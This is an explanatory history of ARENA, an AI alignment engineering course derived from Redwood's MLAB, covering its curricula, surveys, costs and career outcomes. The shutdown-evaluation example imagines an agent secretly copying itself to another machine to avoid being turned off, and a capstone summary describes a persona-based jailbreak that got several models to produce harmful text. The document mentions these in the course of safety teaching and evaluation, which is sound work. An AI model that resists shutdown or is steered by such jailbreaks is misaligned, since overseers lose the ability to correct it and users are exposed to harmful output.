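Other exercises point to a different source. Rushing trained a small transformer to reverse strings of numbers, trained another on Shakespeare in about 25 minutes with Google's free chips, and replicated scaling laws, which describe how a network's loss falls as it gets larger. A simple scaling law has the form

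*L* = (*C*/*N*)^α,

where *N* is the number of weights and *C* and α are constants that researchers fit to their experiments. With an invented α of 0.1, a network with ten times as many weights has 10^(−0.1), or about 79%, of the loss. If both axes of a graph are logarithmic, the law is a straight line, so researchers can measure a few small networks and estimate how a large one will do. Redwood's outlines of MLAB don't include scaling laws. The topic more likely came from the deep learning curriculum of Jacob Hilton, an alignment researcher, which O'Rourke and McDougall name with MLAB as an inspiration for the first ARENA.

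In February 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended a first grant of $18,800 for ARENA. This was after the period covered by Rushing's record and before the second course, so the money could have covered earlier costs or paid for new material.

Redwood seems to have had no formal role in ARENA, since it is not among the program's known funders, hosts or organizers. It contributed the exercises and, indirectly, the people who had taken or taught its courses.

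### Three sources and the question of REMIX

For the second course, O'Rourke and McDougall combined MLAB, Hilton's curriculum and what they had learned from the first ARENA. They also drew on the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. The three outside sources supplied different parts of the course.

MLAB's contribution is clearest in the fundamentals. McDougall credits everyone who worked on the two MLABs because their exercises "underpin most of the first chapter of material". That chapter took five of the second course's 30 days. As in MLAB, participants wrote convolutions, loaded published weights into their own ResNet and built a backpropagation system. *AI-Alignment-Cohort*, Cohere Labs Community's page for a later study group, describes the whole curriculum as drawing heavily on MLAB. This is fair for the subjects and teaching style, but many of the later exercises came from elsewhere.

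Nanda's notebooks were the basis for several sections on transformers. Nanda had also written TransformerLens, a library for reading and changing the values inside a transformer. Participants used it to find induction heads in a two-layer model. With this library, newcomers could start interpretability experiments without Redwood's own software.

ARENA's second course opened only a few months after REMIX and listed exercises on the same three behaviors: induction heads, indirect object identification and balanced parentheses. This overlap makes the exercises look at first as if they came from REMIX.

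McDougall gives a different history for the indirect object identification material. He first heard the topic explained at the second MLAB, months before REMIX. He then started from a demonstration notebook by Nanda and wrote the remaining exercises by replicating the research paper directly. He doesn't mention REMIX in this account. Induction heads were also a standard topic in Nanda's field by then, and could be studied with TransformerLens alone.

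The parentheses exercises are harder to trace. The network was Redwood's, and McDougall knew Redwood's published work on it. He considered using it for exercises on causal tracing, another method of altering a network's internal values, but thought the published analysis was very long and too dependent on the peculiarities of that network. The subject could have reached ARENA through MLAB or through publications. The most likely explanation for the overlap is that REMIX and ARENA both drew on research Redwood had done before either program began.

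Alexandre Variengien, who was in REMIX's circle, had worked on the indirect object and greater-than circuits. At the second ARENA, he mentored a project on how information moves through language models. This personal connection does not mean that ARENA's curriculum came from REMIX.

### Turning research into exercises

McDougall also explains how ARENA could add subjects that MLAB never taught. He starts from working code, such as a public notebook, and replicates the main results until he understands them. In his examples, most of this took one very intense weekend. He then goes back through the code as a student would and turns the important steps into exercises.

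For the indirect object circuit, he first had to write many versions of path patching, the method behind the greater-than study, and some were complicated. He therefore started the exercises with the simplest case, in which participants replace only what one part of the model contributes directly to the final running total. This lets them check the effect of a single route before they trace routes through other parts. The later exercises combine the versions into one function and reproduce the paper's results for the smallest circuit.

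McDougall also revised the exercises on superposition, another topic in the second course. A network is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, so some features have to share dimensions. His early exercises were mostly code from an Anthropic notebook with a few lines removed. He then noticed that a function for drawing graphs hid the calculation of each feature's dimensionality, the fraction of a dimension that the feature gets, and he moved that calculation into its own exercise.

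If *Wᵢ* is the list of numbers representing feature *i*, its dimensionality is

|*Wᵢ*|² / Σⱼ (*Ŵᵢ* · *Wⱼ*)²,

where *Ŵᵢ* is the same list scaled to length 1 and the sum covers all the features, including *i* itself. Suppose two features share a single dimension, with one represented by 1 and the other by −1. For the first, the top of the fraction is 1 and the bottom is 1² + (−1)² = 2, so it gets half a dimension. A feature that overlaps with no other gets a whole one.

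McDougall also tries to end each section with a result, such as a graph or a language model's output, rather than just a passed test. When he gets stuck during the replication and later finds out why, he often turns the solution into a hint for students. This approach suits interpretability particularly well because researchers often publish notebooks that run on small models. It is harder to use for subjects whose experiments need many machines.

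### ARENA 2.0, summer 2023

The second course, ARENA 2.0, ran in London from May 22 to June 30, 2023. Participants shared an office with researchers from the London branch of MATS. The organizers wanted them to learn the relevant skills, take steps toward an alignment career and form their own opinions about different kinds of alignment research. The course lasted six weeks, twice as long as MLAB's main program. The extra time left room for subjects that the two-week courses had cut and for a final capstone project.

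The reinforcement learning chapter went from simple choice problems to deep Q-networks and then to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much each round of training rewards a change in behavior. PPO divides an action's new probability by its old one. If an action worked out better than expected and training has raised its probability from 10% to 15%, the ratio is 1.5. With the common limit of 0.2, PPO rewards the increase only up to a ratio of 1.2, or 12%, so a higher probability brings no further reward until the program has collected new experience. Finally, participants used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a language model for answers that people are expected to prefer.

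In the chapter on training at scale, participants spread training over several chips and made networks smaller with quantization, which stores weights as whole numbers. If the largest weight is 2 and the program can use whole numbers up to 127, it multiplies each weight by 63.5 and rounds the result. A weight of 0.5 becomes 32, which stands for about 0.504. The network needs much less memory but loses a little accuracy. Participants also used libraries from Hugging Face and Microsoft that automate much of this work.

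At the end, O'Rourke and McDougall asked participants to rate each chapter from 1 to 10 on several statements, and received 16 responses. Transformers and interpretability did best, with a median of 9 for both being intellectually challenging and being well structured. Reinforcement learning had medians of 7 for intellectual challenge and 6 for structure, and training at scale had medians of 7 and 5.

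The organizers thought much of the difference arose because fewer people had tested the last two chapters before the course, so more problems remained in them. This is plausible, since two MLABs and several winter bootcamps had used versions of the fundamentals, and Nanda's notebooks already had their own readers. But some participants who had come to learn about RLHF or training at scale described a problem that more testing alone wouldn't fix. They said they learned only a little because the libraries did too much for them, and they would have preferred to build things from first principles. MLAB's designers had wanted participants to write their own versions for this reason, and ARENA got its lowest scores for structure where it had moved furthest from that practice.

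The chapter on training at scale scored low for structure, but most participants thought they couldn't have learned the material without ARENA. They rated this at 8 out of 10, the same as for transformers and interpretability. The organizers decided to move the chapter's most important parts into other chapters and have participants implement more from scratch.

The capstone projects went much better than the organizers had expected, and several participants kept working on theirs long after the course. One group automated a way to get around language models' safeguards by having them play a character. The group got GPT-4, Claude 2 and Vicuna, an open model, to write harmful text, and tested the attack across 43 categories of misuse. Another group looked inside a maze-solving network to find where it had learned the wrong goal. These projects are better evidence of research ability than finished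 exercises, because participants had no prewritten steps to follow. But O'Rourke and McDougall described a selection of the projects they found impressive, and they had no standard way to grade the rest. They wanted future projects judged on criteria such as originality, depth and whether others could replicate the results.

### Too much interpretability?

Mechanistic interpretability was the best-rated chapter, but the organizers worried that it had taken up a very large part of the course, and they thought ARENA could be much more balanced. They saw good reasons for teaching it: experiments give quick feedback, beginners don't need much background or computing power, and many problems are open. These reasons mostly show that the subject is easy to teach and to start, not that it would do more for safety than other research.

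O'Rourke and McDougall acknowledged that interpretability was so popular with new researchers partly because of teaching material like ARENA's. Newcomers went into a field with good exercises, and some could then write more exercises. A median rating of 9 may therefore be due more to Nanda's and McDougall's material than to the importance of the subject.

The organizers planned to add methods that use a model's internals to change its behavior, and to give more attention to adversarial training and scalable oversight, which is research on supervising AI systems when people can't easily check their work. Other safety topics would wait until after the third course. The organizers wanted to write that material with experts, and they worried that widely available, high-quality lessons might help people make AI more capable without making it safer. Redwood shared MLAB only on request, which would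 have limited that risk, whether or not that was the reason. ARENA accepted more of the risk by putting its exercises online.

### Cost and jobs

O'Rourke and McDougall called the second course quite expensive. Open Philanthropy had recommended two further grants for ARENA in May 2023. According to Open Philanthropy, the first grant, of $223,569, went to Conjecture, an alignment company that was to host the program. The second, of $146,165, went to AI Safety Support, according to *AI Safety Support — AI Safety Technical Program* by Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving.

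The two grants totaled $369,734. If the second course used all of it and only the 16 people who answered the survey took part, it cost about $23,000 per person. The figure would be lower if more people took part or some of the money was left over. The organizers thought they could get most of the value for much less, partly by moving to the new office of the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), where desks would cost less.

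They also asked whether there were enough jobs. Redwood had been able to hire people it met at MLAB, but ARENA was not a research organization and depended on other employers. Jobs at the leading safety teams were rare and very competitive, but O'Rourke and McDougall thought there were enough to make the course worthwhile. Recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic had contacted ARENA straight after the course ended to ask about promising participants. By the time of the report in September, one participant had joined an OpenAI team that evaluates dangerous capabilities, and another had reached the last round of interviews for an engineering job at Google DeepMind.

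One hire in three months is weak evidence for or against ARENA's effectiveness. Many participants were undergraduates who wouldn't look for a full-time job for at least a year, and the one who was hired might have found a job without ARENA. The organizers planned to contact everyone again after about six months. They hoped ARENA would lead participants who were not ready for a job to a research program such as MATS, and several went straight to a summer fellowship in Cambridge.

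In the survey, all 16 respondents agreed that they had learned practical skills they would need in their ideal job, 14 of them strongly. Thirteen strongly agreed that they had more valuable connections in the field. Only five strongly agreed that they were now more confident of being a good fit for it, while seven agreed, three were neutral and one disagreed. Some had become more interested in AI governance, which surprised the organizers, who had meant to train technical researchers. The course also aimed to help people form their own opinions, so this was a reasonable outcome, though a count of engineering jobs would not include it.

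On November 7, 2023, McDougall and O'Rourke opened applications for another course.

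## ARENA from 2023 to 2026: what it kept of MLAB and what its results show

McDougall and O'Rourke planned the third ARENA for four weeks, compared with six for the second (*AI Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA)*, 2023). It was also smaller, with 11 participants, and was the first course at LISA's shared office. ARENA had arranged the second in a WeWork building in Moorgate.

ARENA participants at LISA work among people who already do AI safety research, as MLAB's did at Constellation. By the fourth course, according to ARENA, 80 to 100 people from safety organizations, universities and other training programs were using the office. That course was three times the size of the third and added a week on evaluating language models. It also had a new team, with Chloe Li as program lead and James Fox as director. McDougall, who had taught throughout the third course, no longer taught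 full-time. Since the fifth course, James Hindmarch has led the program, Joly Scriven has run its operations and David Quarel has been head teaching assistant.

| Course | Dates | Applications | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 3.0 | January 8 to February 2, 2024 | unknown | 11 |
| ARENA 4.0 | September 2 to October 4, 2024 | about 350 | 33 |
| ARENA 5.0 | April 28 to May 30, 2025 | about 350 | 28 |
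| ARENA 6.0 | September 1 to October 3, 2025 | about 280 | 27 |
| ARENA 7.0 | January 5 to February 6, 2026 | about 370 | 29 |
| ARENA 8.0 | May 25 to June 26, 2026 | 571 | 26, after one left early |
| ARENA 9.0 | October 5 to November 6, 2026 | unknown | about 30 planned |

ARENA planned to keep the structure of its ninth course broadly the same as that of the eighth. It does not seem to have published any results from the ninth course by early December 2026. The organizers want to expand their in-person teaching in the near future, but have not given a date or said by how much.

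Open Philanthropy paid for much of the growth. After a small first grant in February 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended £100,000 for ARENA. Open Philanthropy (2024) added £245,895 in July 2024, and Open Philanthropy (2025) another £817,200, or about $1 million. (The foundation has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving.)

If the 2024 grant paid only for the fourth course, that course cost about £7,450 (about $9,600) per participant, less than half the roughly $23,000 for the second course. The 2025 grant probably covered the next three courses, since the organizers describe the seventh as part of their "2025 grant period". In that case the cost would be about £9,700 per participant, although some of the money may have gone toward new teaching material. Like MLAB, ARENA pays for travel, housing and food but doesn't give participants a stipend, which helps keep costs down.

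ARENA's report on its fourth course described the course as a comparatively low-cost way for people to find out whether alignment engineering suits them. A reader asked what it cost and thought a hackathon would be much cheaper. The organizers replied that a hackathon offers only initial exposure, but they gave no figure for their own costs. The reader has a point about people who only want to test their interest. Five weeks of housing and teaching makes more sense for people who have mostly decided on the field and need the skills.

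### From MLAB to ARENA 8.0

The table compares the first MLAB with ARENA's courses of 2023 and 2026.

| Subject | MLAB, January 2022 | ARENA 2.0, 2023 | ARENA 8.0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 weeks, plus an optional project week | 6 weeks | 5 weeks, the first optional |
| Fundamentals | PyTorch, ResNet, optimizers, backpropagation | The same subjects, in 5 days | The same subjects, in the optional week |
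| Transformers | BERT and GPT-2 from scratch | A transformer from scratch | GPT-2 from scratch |
| Interpretability | Techniques for ResNet and GPT-2 | Induction heads, indirect objects, parentheses, superposition | Induction heads, indirect objects, superposition, sparse autoencoders, linear probes, activation oracles, attribution graphs |
| Reinforcement learning | DQN, policy gradients, training language models | DQN, PPO, RLHF | DQN, PPO, RLHF, RLVR |
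| Training on many machines | Three ways to divide the work | A 4-day chapter | No chapter |
| Model evaluations | None | None | One week, including AI control |
| Alignment science | None, apart from an optional day on eliciting latent knowledge | None | Five new sets of exercises |
| Final project | Optional week | About 6 days | One week |
| Pair programming | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fundamentals have changed least since MLAB. Participants still build a ResNet and implement backpropagation. ARENA also kept MLAB's renderer. A learner's page titled *ARENA* lists a ray-tracing exercise in PyTorch among the course's preparatory work. Participants may skip the fundamentals week if they know the material, but 25 of the 27 who started the eighth course took it.

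ARENA participants also still build GPT-2. One participant in the eighth course said that the day spent building it felt like learning "months of work in just a few hours". By the end of the course, 16 of the 26 participants rated their confidence that they could build a one-layer transformer from scratch at 10 out of 10. ARENA dropped BERT from the list of topics, as the two-week courses in England had.

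ARENA has kept MLAB's pair programming, with some additions. At the end of each day, participants spend about two minutes on a feedback form that asks, among other things, how well they worked with their partner, and an algorithm uses the answers to choose future pairs. Participants can also ask for help on Slack. According to ARENA, pair programming divided opinion in the eighth course more than anything else did, though many participants considered it the best format for the material.

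The organizers dropped the chapter on training at scale, as they had planned after its poor ratings in 2023. The topics for 2026 include fine-tuning language models but not splitting a network across several chips, which MLAB spent part of two weeks on.

They had also wanted interpretability to take up less of the course. Transformers and interpretability went from a third of the teaching days in the second course (8 of 24) to a quarter in the eighth (5 of 20). In the eighth course, 9 of the 26 participants chose it as their favorite subject, more than chose any other. But one participant asked whether ARENA should reduce it further, given how priorities in the industry were changing.

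### New methods in the old chapters

A linear probe tests whether a network's activations contain some piece of information. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and turns the total *z* into a probability, 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)). A researcher might train one to tell true statements from false ones. Suppose a layer produces only two activations, 2 and −1, and the probe has learned weights of 1.5 and 1 and a constant of −1. The total is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so the probe gives a 73% probability that the statement is true.

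A probe can succeed even if the network never uses the information the probe finds, so researchers also change the activations and watch what the model does. Inference-time intervention, another topic in the same week, shifts activations along a direction, such as one found by a probe. Linear probes have been on ARENA's list since the fourth course. In 2026, McDougall's team expanded the material and added activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and attribution graphs, which trace how features inside a model influence one another and the output.

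Quarel's new reinforcement learning material covers reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). Unlike RLHF, RLVR uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions. The model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so training does not require predicting how a person would judge the answer.

For the ninth course, ARENA also listed group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way to train on such rewards. PPO usually needs an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If one of four answers is correct, the average reward is 0.25. The correct answer is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below, so training makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong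 ones less likely. Most versions also divide these differences by how much the rewards vary within the group. If all four answers are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question.

The same list includes low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a programmer freezes the table and trains two narrow ones, 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, whose product is the right size to add to the original. This leaves 16,000 numbers to train instead of a million.

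### Alignment science and AI control

ARENA's newest chapter, which McDougall wrote in early 2026, is much more directly about alignment than MLAB's main curriculum was. It has five sets of exercises, each designed to take one or two days:

- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations.
- **Science of misalignment:** how to work out why a model did something that looks harmful.
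- **Interpreting reasoning models:** how to study models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.
- **LLM psychology and thought anchors:** how models behave as characters, and which sentences in their reasoning most affect the rest.
- **Investigator agents:** AI agents that question or test another model to find bad behavior.

The whole chapter would take five to ten days, but the eighth course had no extra week for it. Participants liked the exercises, although some sets took longer than the day allotted. The interpretability week was already crowded, and several people reported getting through only about half of the intended material. ARENA now has far more material than it can teach in five weeks, so participants increasingly have to choose what to study.

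ARENA added AI control to the evaluations week at the same time, with exercises by Hindmarch. Newcomers can therefore learn the basics of Redwood's current field in a course that grew out of MLAB, though Redwood does not seem to have been involved. Participants in the eighth course responded well to the material, and one of their most frequent requests was to cover control in more depth.

They also asked to be taught how to work with AI agents that write and run code. According to the announcement of the ninth course, the fundamentals week will include some advice on "using GPT-3 and 4 to streamline your learning". ARENA used the same words in 2024, so they probably describe the present course poorly. The organizers have said only that they will weigh the request against their other plans.

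### Building a benchmark

Li's team added the evaluations week in 2024 because evaluations had become crucial to AI safety and the team knew of no high-quality teaching material on them. One of its main exercises is to build a multiple-choice benchmark, a set of questions that measures some ability or tendency, and then to test current models on it. Participants run the test with Inspect, a software library from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). With an invented example, the work goes roughly like this:

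1. Describe a danger and how it could lead to harm. A participant might worry that an AI agent would resist a shutdown, because people could then no longer correct its mistakes.
2. Decide what behavior would be evidence of this, and write a few questions by hand. In one, an agent that manages a company's servers learns that the staff will turn it off that evening. It can finish its current task, write notes for its replacement, ask for the reason or secretly copy itself to another machine. Only the last option is worrying.
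3. Write a program that sends these examples to a language model and asks it for several hundred similar questions in varied settings.
4. Have a model grade the new questions against written criteria and discard the unclear or repetitive ones. Read some of the rest, since the grader may overlook the same problems as the model that wrote them.
5. Load the questions into Inspect, with the options and the answer to look for. Specify what each model should do before it answers, such as reason step by step, and how to score the answer.
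6. Shuffle the options, in case a model tends to pick a particular letter. Then run several models and compare how often they choose the worrying option.

The comparison is harder than it looks. Suppose that on 200 questions, model A chooses the worrying option 30% of the time and model B 24%. A model that guessed at random among four options would choose it 25% of the time, so neither result is far from guessing. The standard error, a measure of how much a percentage would vary by chance from one set of questions to another, is

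√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the percentage written as a fraction and *n* is the number of questions. This is about 3.2 percentage points for model A and 3.0 for model B. Treating the two results as independent, the difference of 6 points has a standard error of √(3.2² + 3.0²), or about 4.4. A gap of that size could easily be chance. With 2,000 questions, its standard error would be about 1.4 points and the gap would be hard to dismiss, unless many of the questions were near copies of each other.

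Some participants in the eighth course wanted more guidance on baselines, statistical significance and the difference between a strong evaluation and a weak one. They also found the exercises less polished than those of earlier weeks and said it took longer to find out whether their work was on track.

Part of the trouble is that a new benchmark, unlike a participant's own copy of BERT, has no original to check it against. A participant can write working code, get a clear number and still have measured the wrong thing. Researchers face the same difficulty, however, and MLAB's prepared exercises gave participants no practice in choosing what to measure.

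The evaluations week has improved since 2024, when bugs in the code were the most common complaint. Only 12 of the 33 participants filled in a separate form about the week, and they rated it 4.9 out of 7 for enjoyment. The organizers then reduced the time spent writing prompts by hand and emphasized agents more. ARENA rebuilt that part with Inspect for the sixth course. Even so, only one of the 26 participants in the eighth course named evaluations as their favorite subject. Several who criticized the week still wanted ARENA to keep it.

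### What the surveys measure

Since the fifth course, ARENA has asked participants to rate their skills from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (expert), before the first day and again on the last day. There is no comparison group. The table gives the average ratings before and after.

| | ARENA 5.0 | ARENA 6.0 | ARENA 7.0 | ARENA 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3.4 → 6.1 | 3.7 → 6.1 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 |
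| Reinforcement learning | 3.2 → 6.4 | 3.2 → 5.8 | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 |
| Model evaluations | 3.9 → 7.5 | 4.2 → 7.0 | 4.5 → 7.9 | 3.7 → 7.3 |
| Estimated weeks to learn the material alone | 9.3 | 10.8 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| Enjoyment of the course | 9.3 | 8.9 | 9.7 | 8.8 |

All four groups felt considerably more skilled at the end, by 2.4 to 3.6 points in every subject. Gains this consistent are unlikely to be due to chance, but one would expect them from almost any full-time course in subjects that people have barely studied.

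The differences between courses are less informative. ARENA called the results of the seventh course the best since its current staff took over, but the average final interpretability rating fell from 7.0 to 6.4 in the eighth. In groups this small, one person changing their rating by three points moves the average by about 0.1. If individual ratings typically lie about 1.5 points from the average, chance alone would often produce a gap of 0.4 between two such groups. The organizers also suggest that the drop may reflect the eighth group's many doctoral researchers from other fields, who were especially aware of what they didn't know. Twelve of the 26 participants had or were working toward a doctorate.

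Enjoyment fell partly for reasons unrelated to teaching. The eighth course took place during a series of heatwaves, and participants slept in rooms without air conditioning, 40 minutes from the office. About ten participants also criticized the morning lectures, mostly for being rushed, while a similar number praised the lectures.

A more basic problem with self-ratings is that people's standards change as they learn. Someone might rate themselves 4 in interpretability at the start of the course, then discover how much the subject contains and realize that 2 would have been more accurate. If they rate themselves 6 at the end, the survey records a gain of two points instead of four. Some participants in the sixth course thought this had happened to them. The opposite error is also possible, and would make the course look better than it was.

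The organizers asked participants in the next two courses to judge their original ratings in hindsight. In the seventh, about equal numbers thought they had rated themselves too high, too low and correctly. In the eighth, most thought their ratings were broadly accurate, a significant minority said they had underestimated themselves and two said they had overestimated themselves. So there is no consistent bias to correct for.

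Ratings for specific tasks are somewhat better evidence, because participants have a clearer idea of what a 7 means. In the eighth course, confidence in building a DQN agent rose from 3.3 to 7.9, and confidence in identifying a circuit rose from 4.3 to 7.9. But participants had just done these tasks with a partner, instructions and a teaching assistant nearby, so their ratings don't show whether they could do them alone three months later.

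ARENA already gives applicants a coding assessment. It could also have participants do a short task without help before and after the course, and compare the results. The later reports also lack the standard scores for final projects that O'Rourke and McDougall wanted in 2023.

People who passed selection but then couldn't come could also serve as a comparison group. Every course has had some: five for the fifth, four for the sixth, nine for the seventh and eight for the eighth. The organizers found them as promising as those who came, so they would make a better comparison than rejected applicants. The group is small, though, and some would have to be left out because they attended a later course. People may also stay away for reasons that affect their careers. For example, one withdrew from the sixth course to take a job.

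The report on the eighth course gives two numbers for these offers. In the summary, ARENA says it made 30 offers; later, it says it selected 35 people, of whom eight couldn't attend, which fits the 27 who started. The 30 may be the number of places, since ARENA aims to fill 30 each time. Either way, between 5% and 6% of applicants received an offer, so the discrepancy doesn't matter much. Other small inconsistencies, such as a final interpretability rating of 6.3 in one place and 6.4 in another, are a reason not to put weight on tenths of a point.

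### Nine weeks alone

The estimate of 9.6 weeks is the sum of four averages: 2.6 weeks for the fundamentals, 2.4 for transformers and interpretability, 3.3 for reinforcement learning and 1.3 for evaluations. It leaves out the week of final projects, so it should be compared with the four weeks of teaching, not the full five. By participants' own estimates, the course made them about 2.4 times as fast.

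Participants were guessing about something they had never tried, at the end of a course they had enjoyed. Still, the estimate has been fairly stable, at between 9.3 and 10.8 weeks in five courses. For the fourth course, ARENA specified that people studying alone would have its exercises, so the estimate was meant to measure the benefit of the teachers, partners and setting. The low figure for the evaluations week is consistent with participants' comments that they could have learned much of that material on their own.

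Participants' estimate for transformers and interpretability fell from 3.2 weeks in the seventh course to 2.4 in the eighth. ARENA doesn't explain the drop, but one possible reason is that participants were estimating the time needed to reach their own level, and several had covered only half of the material.

Without ARENA, many people would not have studied for nine weeks on their own. One participant in the eighth course said its main benefit was that it "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". A participant in the fifth course had started the exercises at home and was losing momentum after a week. If others are like these two, comparing how fast people learn with and without the course understates what it adds, because they would never have finished alone.

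### Jobs before and after the course

At the end of the eighth course, six of the 26 participants had full-time jobs in AI safety starting within four months. ARENA called the career results "an exceptional return into the AI safety talent pool", but all six had secured their jobs before the course began, so ARENA can't have helped them get hired.

Another six were partway through applying for specific jobs, and two of them said this was a direct result of being at ARENA or LISA. The organizers call these two cases "counterfactual placements", which is premature because neither person had been offered a job yet. Of the remaining participants, eight were applying for jobs in AI safety, five planned to, and one intended to work where AI safety and biosecurity meet.

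Earlier courses have a similar record. By the end of the fourth, four people had full-time safety jobs. A reader was impressed that they had completed entire hiring processes so quickly and asked what would have happened without ARENA, but seems to have received no answer. Eight participants in the fifth had confirmed positions, including some doctoral positions, but ARENA acknowledged that most already had their offers when the course began. Four in the sixth had confirmed full-time work, which for some may have meant continuing what they already did, and one more had found a part-time job through the course. ARENA reported no confirmed full-time jobs at the end of the seventh.

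Counting jobs on the last day of a course misses many that participants get later, because most hiring takes longer than five weeks. For example, Liza Tennant took part in the fifth course after doctoral work at University College London, and three months later she returned to speak at the sixth as a researcher at Google DeepMind. Her case also shows how hard it is to credit the course for a job, because she was already a specialist in reinforcement learning and gave a guest talk on it while she was a participant.

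People who already have a job can benefit too. Participants in the fifth course who had job offers came largely because they expected the material to help them do the work better. Eight participants in the eighth course were already in AI safety jobs or fellowships. As with MLAB, counting participants' later careers would not measure this benefit.

Like MLAB, ARENA selects for people who are likely to go into AI safety. Participants in the eighth course rated their confidence that the field was right for them at 7.4 out of 10 before the course and 8.7 after it. In the seventh course, the rating rose only from 8.3 to 8.7. Two people in the fourth course became less sure, which the organizers also counted as a useful result. Such doubt can save someone from changing careers for work that doesn't suit them.

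Long-term results would be more informative than any of these surveys, but ARENA does not seem to have published any, including from the six-month follow-up that O'Rourke and McDougall had planned for the second course. Its announcements list places where alumni have gone, including Apollo Research, METR, the UK's AISI and the research programs MATS and LASR Labs. The announcement of the fourth course also lists Anthropic and OpenAI. These lists have no numbers, so they show that some alumni work on AI safety but not how many do, or how many did before the course.

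About 150 people have taken part in the third through eighth courses, few enough to trace individually. A table showing what each person was doing before the course and a year later would be a large improvement, especially if it included the same information for people who were accepted but couldn't come.

Participants may benefit most from the people they meet. They rated the value of working at LISA at 9.9 out of 10 in the seventh course and 9.4 in the eighth, higher than the teaching both times. Many said they had learned most about the field at shared lunches and dinners. When asked in the eighth course for their most valuable gain, 18 participants mentioned skills and knowledge and 12 mentioned personal connections. LISA has become popular, and four people said it was now too crowded for them to concentrate.

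### Other courses that use the material

People outside ARENA's courses soon began using its open exercises. By September 2023, more than 300 people had joined a Slack group for studying them, and the site had received over 2,800 unique visitors. Neel Nanda's MATS participants used the exercises in their training, and 6 of the 15 rated them among their three most helpful resources. ML for Good asked to use parts of the material for its bootcamp, and prospective organizers of an interpretability program in Southeast Asia also contacted ARENA.

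The exercises have since returned to Oxford, where Rio P organized a small version of MLAB. OAISI, an AI safety group there, scheduled the Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford (ARBOx) for June 30 to July 11, 2025, with content from ARENA. Participants would build GPT-2 small, learn interpretability techniques, get a brief introduction to reinforcement learning and reproduce a paper or two, such as Redwood's paper on indirect objects. They would have lectures in the morning and program in pairs for the rest of the day. The organizers wanted people who were new to interpretability, so ARBOx was open to less experienced applicants than ARENA, which says it is not a true entry-level program.

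In the United States, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which received money for bootcamps in 2023, now runs a three-week course called CAMBRIA based on ARENA's curriculum. The course was due to run in New York from July 6 to 24, 2026, according to the listing site Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker. Informal groups also use the exercises. For example, the learner whose page lists the ray-tracing exercise worked through them with a study group during a programming retreat.

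It is unclear how well these courses work or how many people have finished the material on their own. Website visitors may read one page and leave, and participants' accounts suggest that it is hard to keep studying alone. But other courses can reach many more people than the 25 to 35 who fit into each ARENA program, at little cost to ARENA's organizers.

In 2025, the organizers decided that their in-person course was working well and that they would do more good by helping outside groups and independent learners. They planned recorded lectures, walkthroughs of important exercises and guidebooks for teaching assistants on other courses. By early 2026, ARENA had moved its material to a new learning site and hoped to hire a full-time content developer to keep it current. The organizers also invited someone to teach the curriculum in the San Francisco Bay Area, where Redwood had run MLAB, and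 offered to help.
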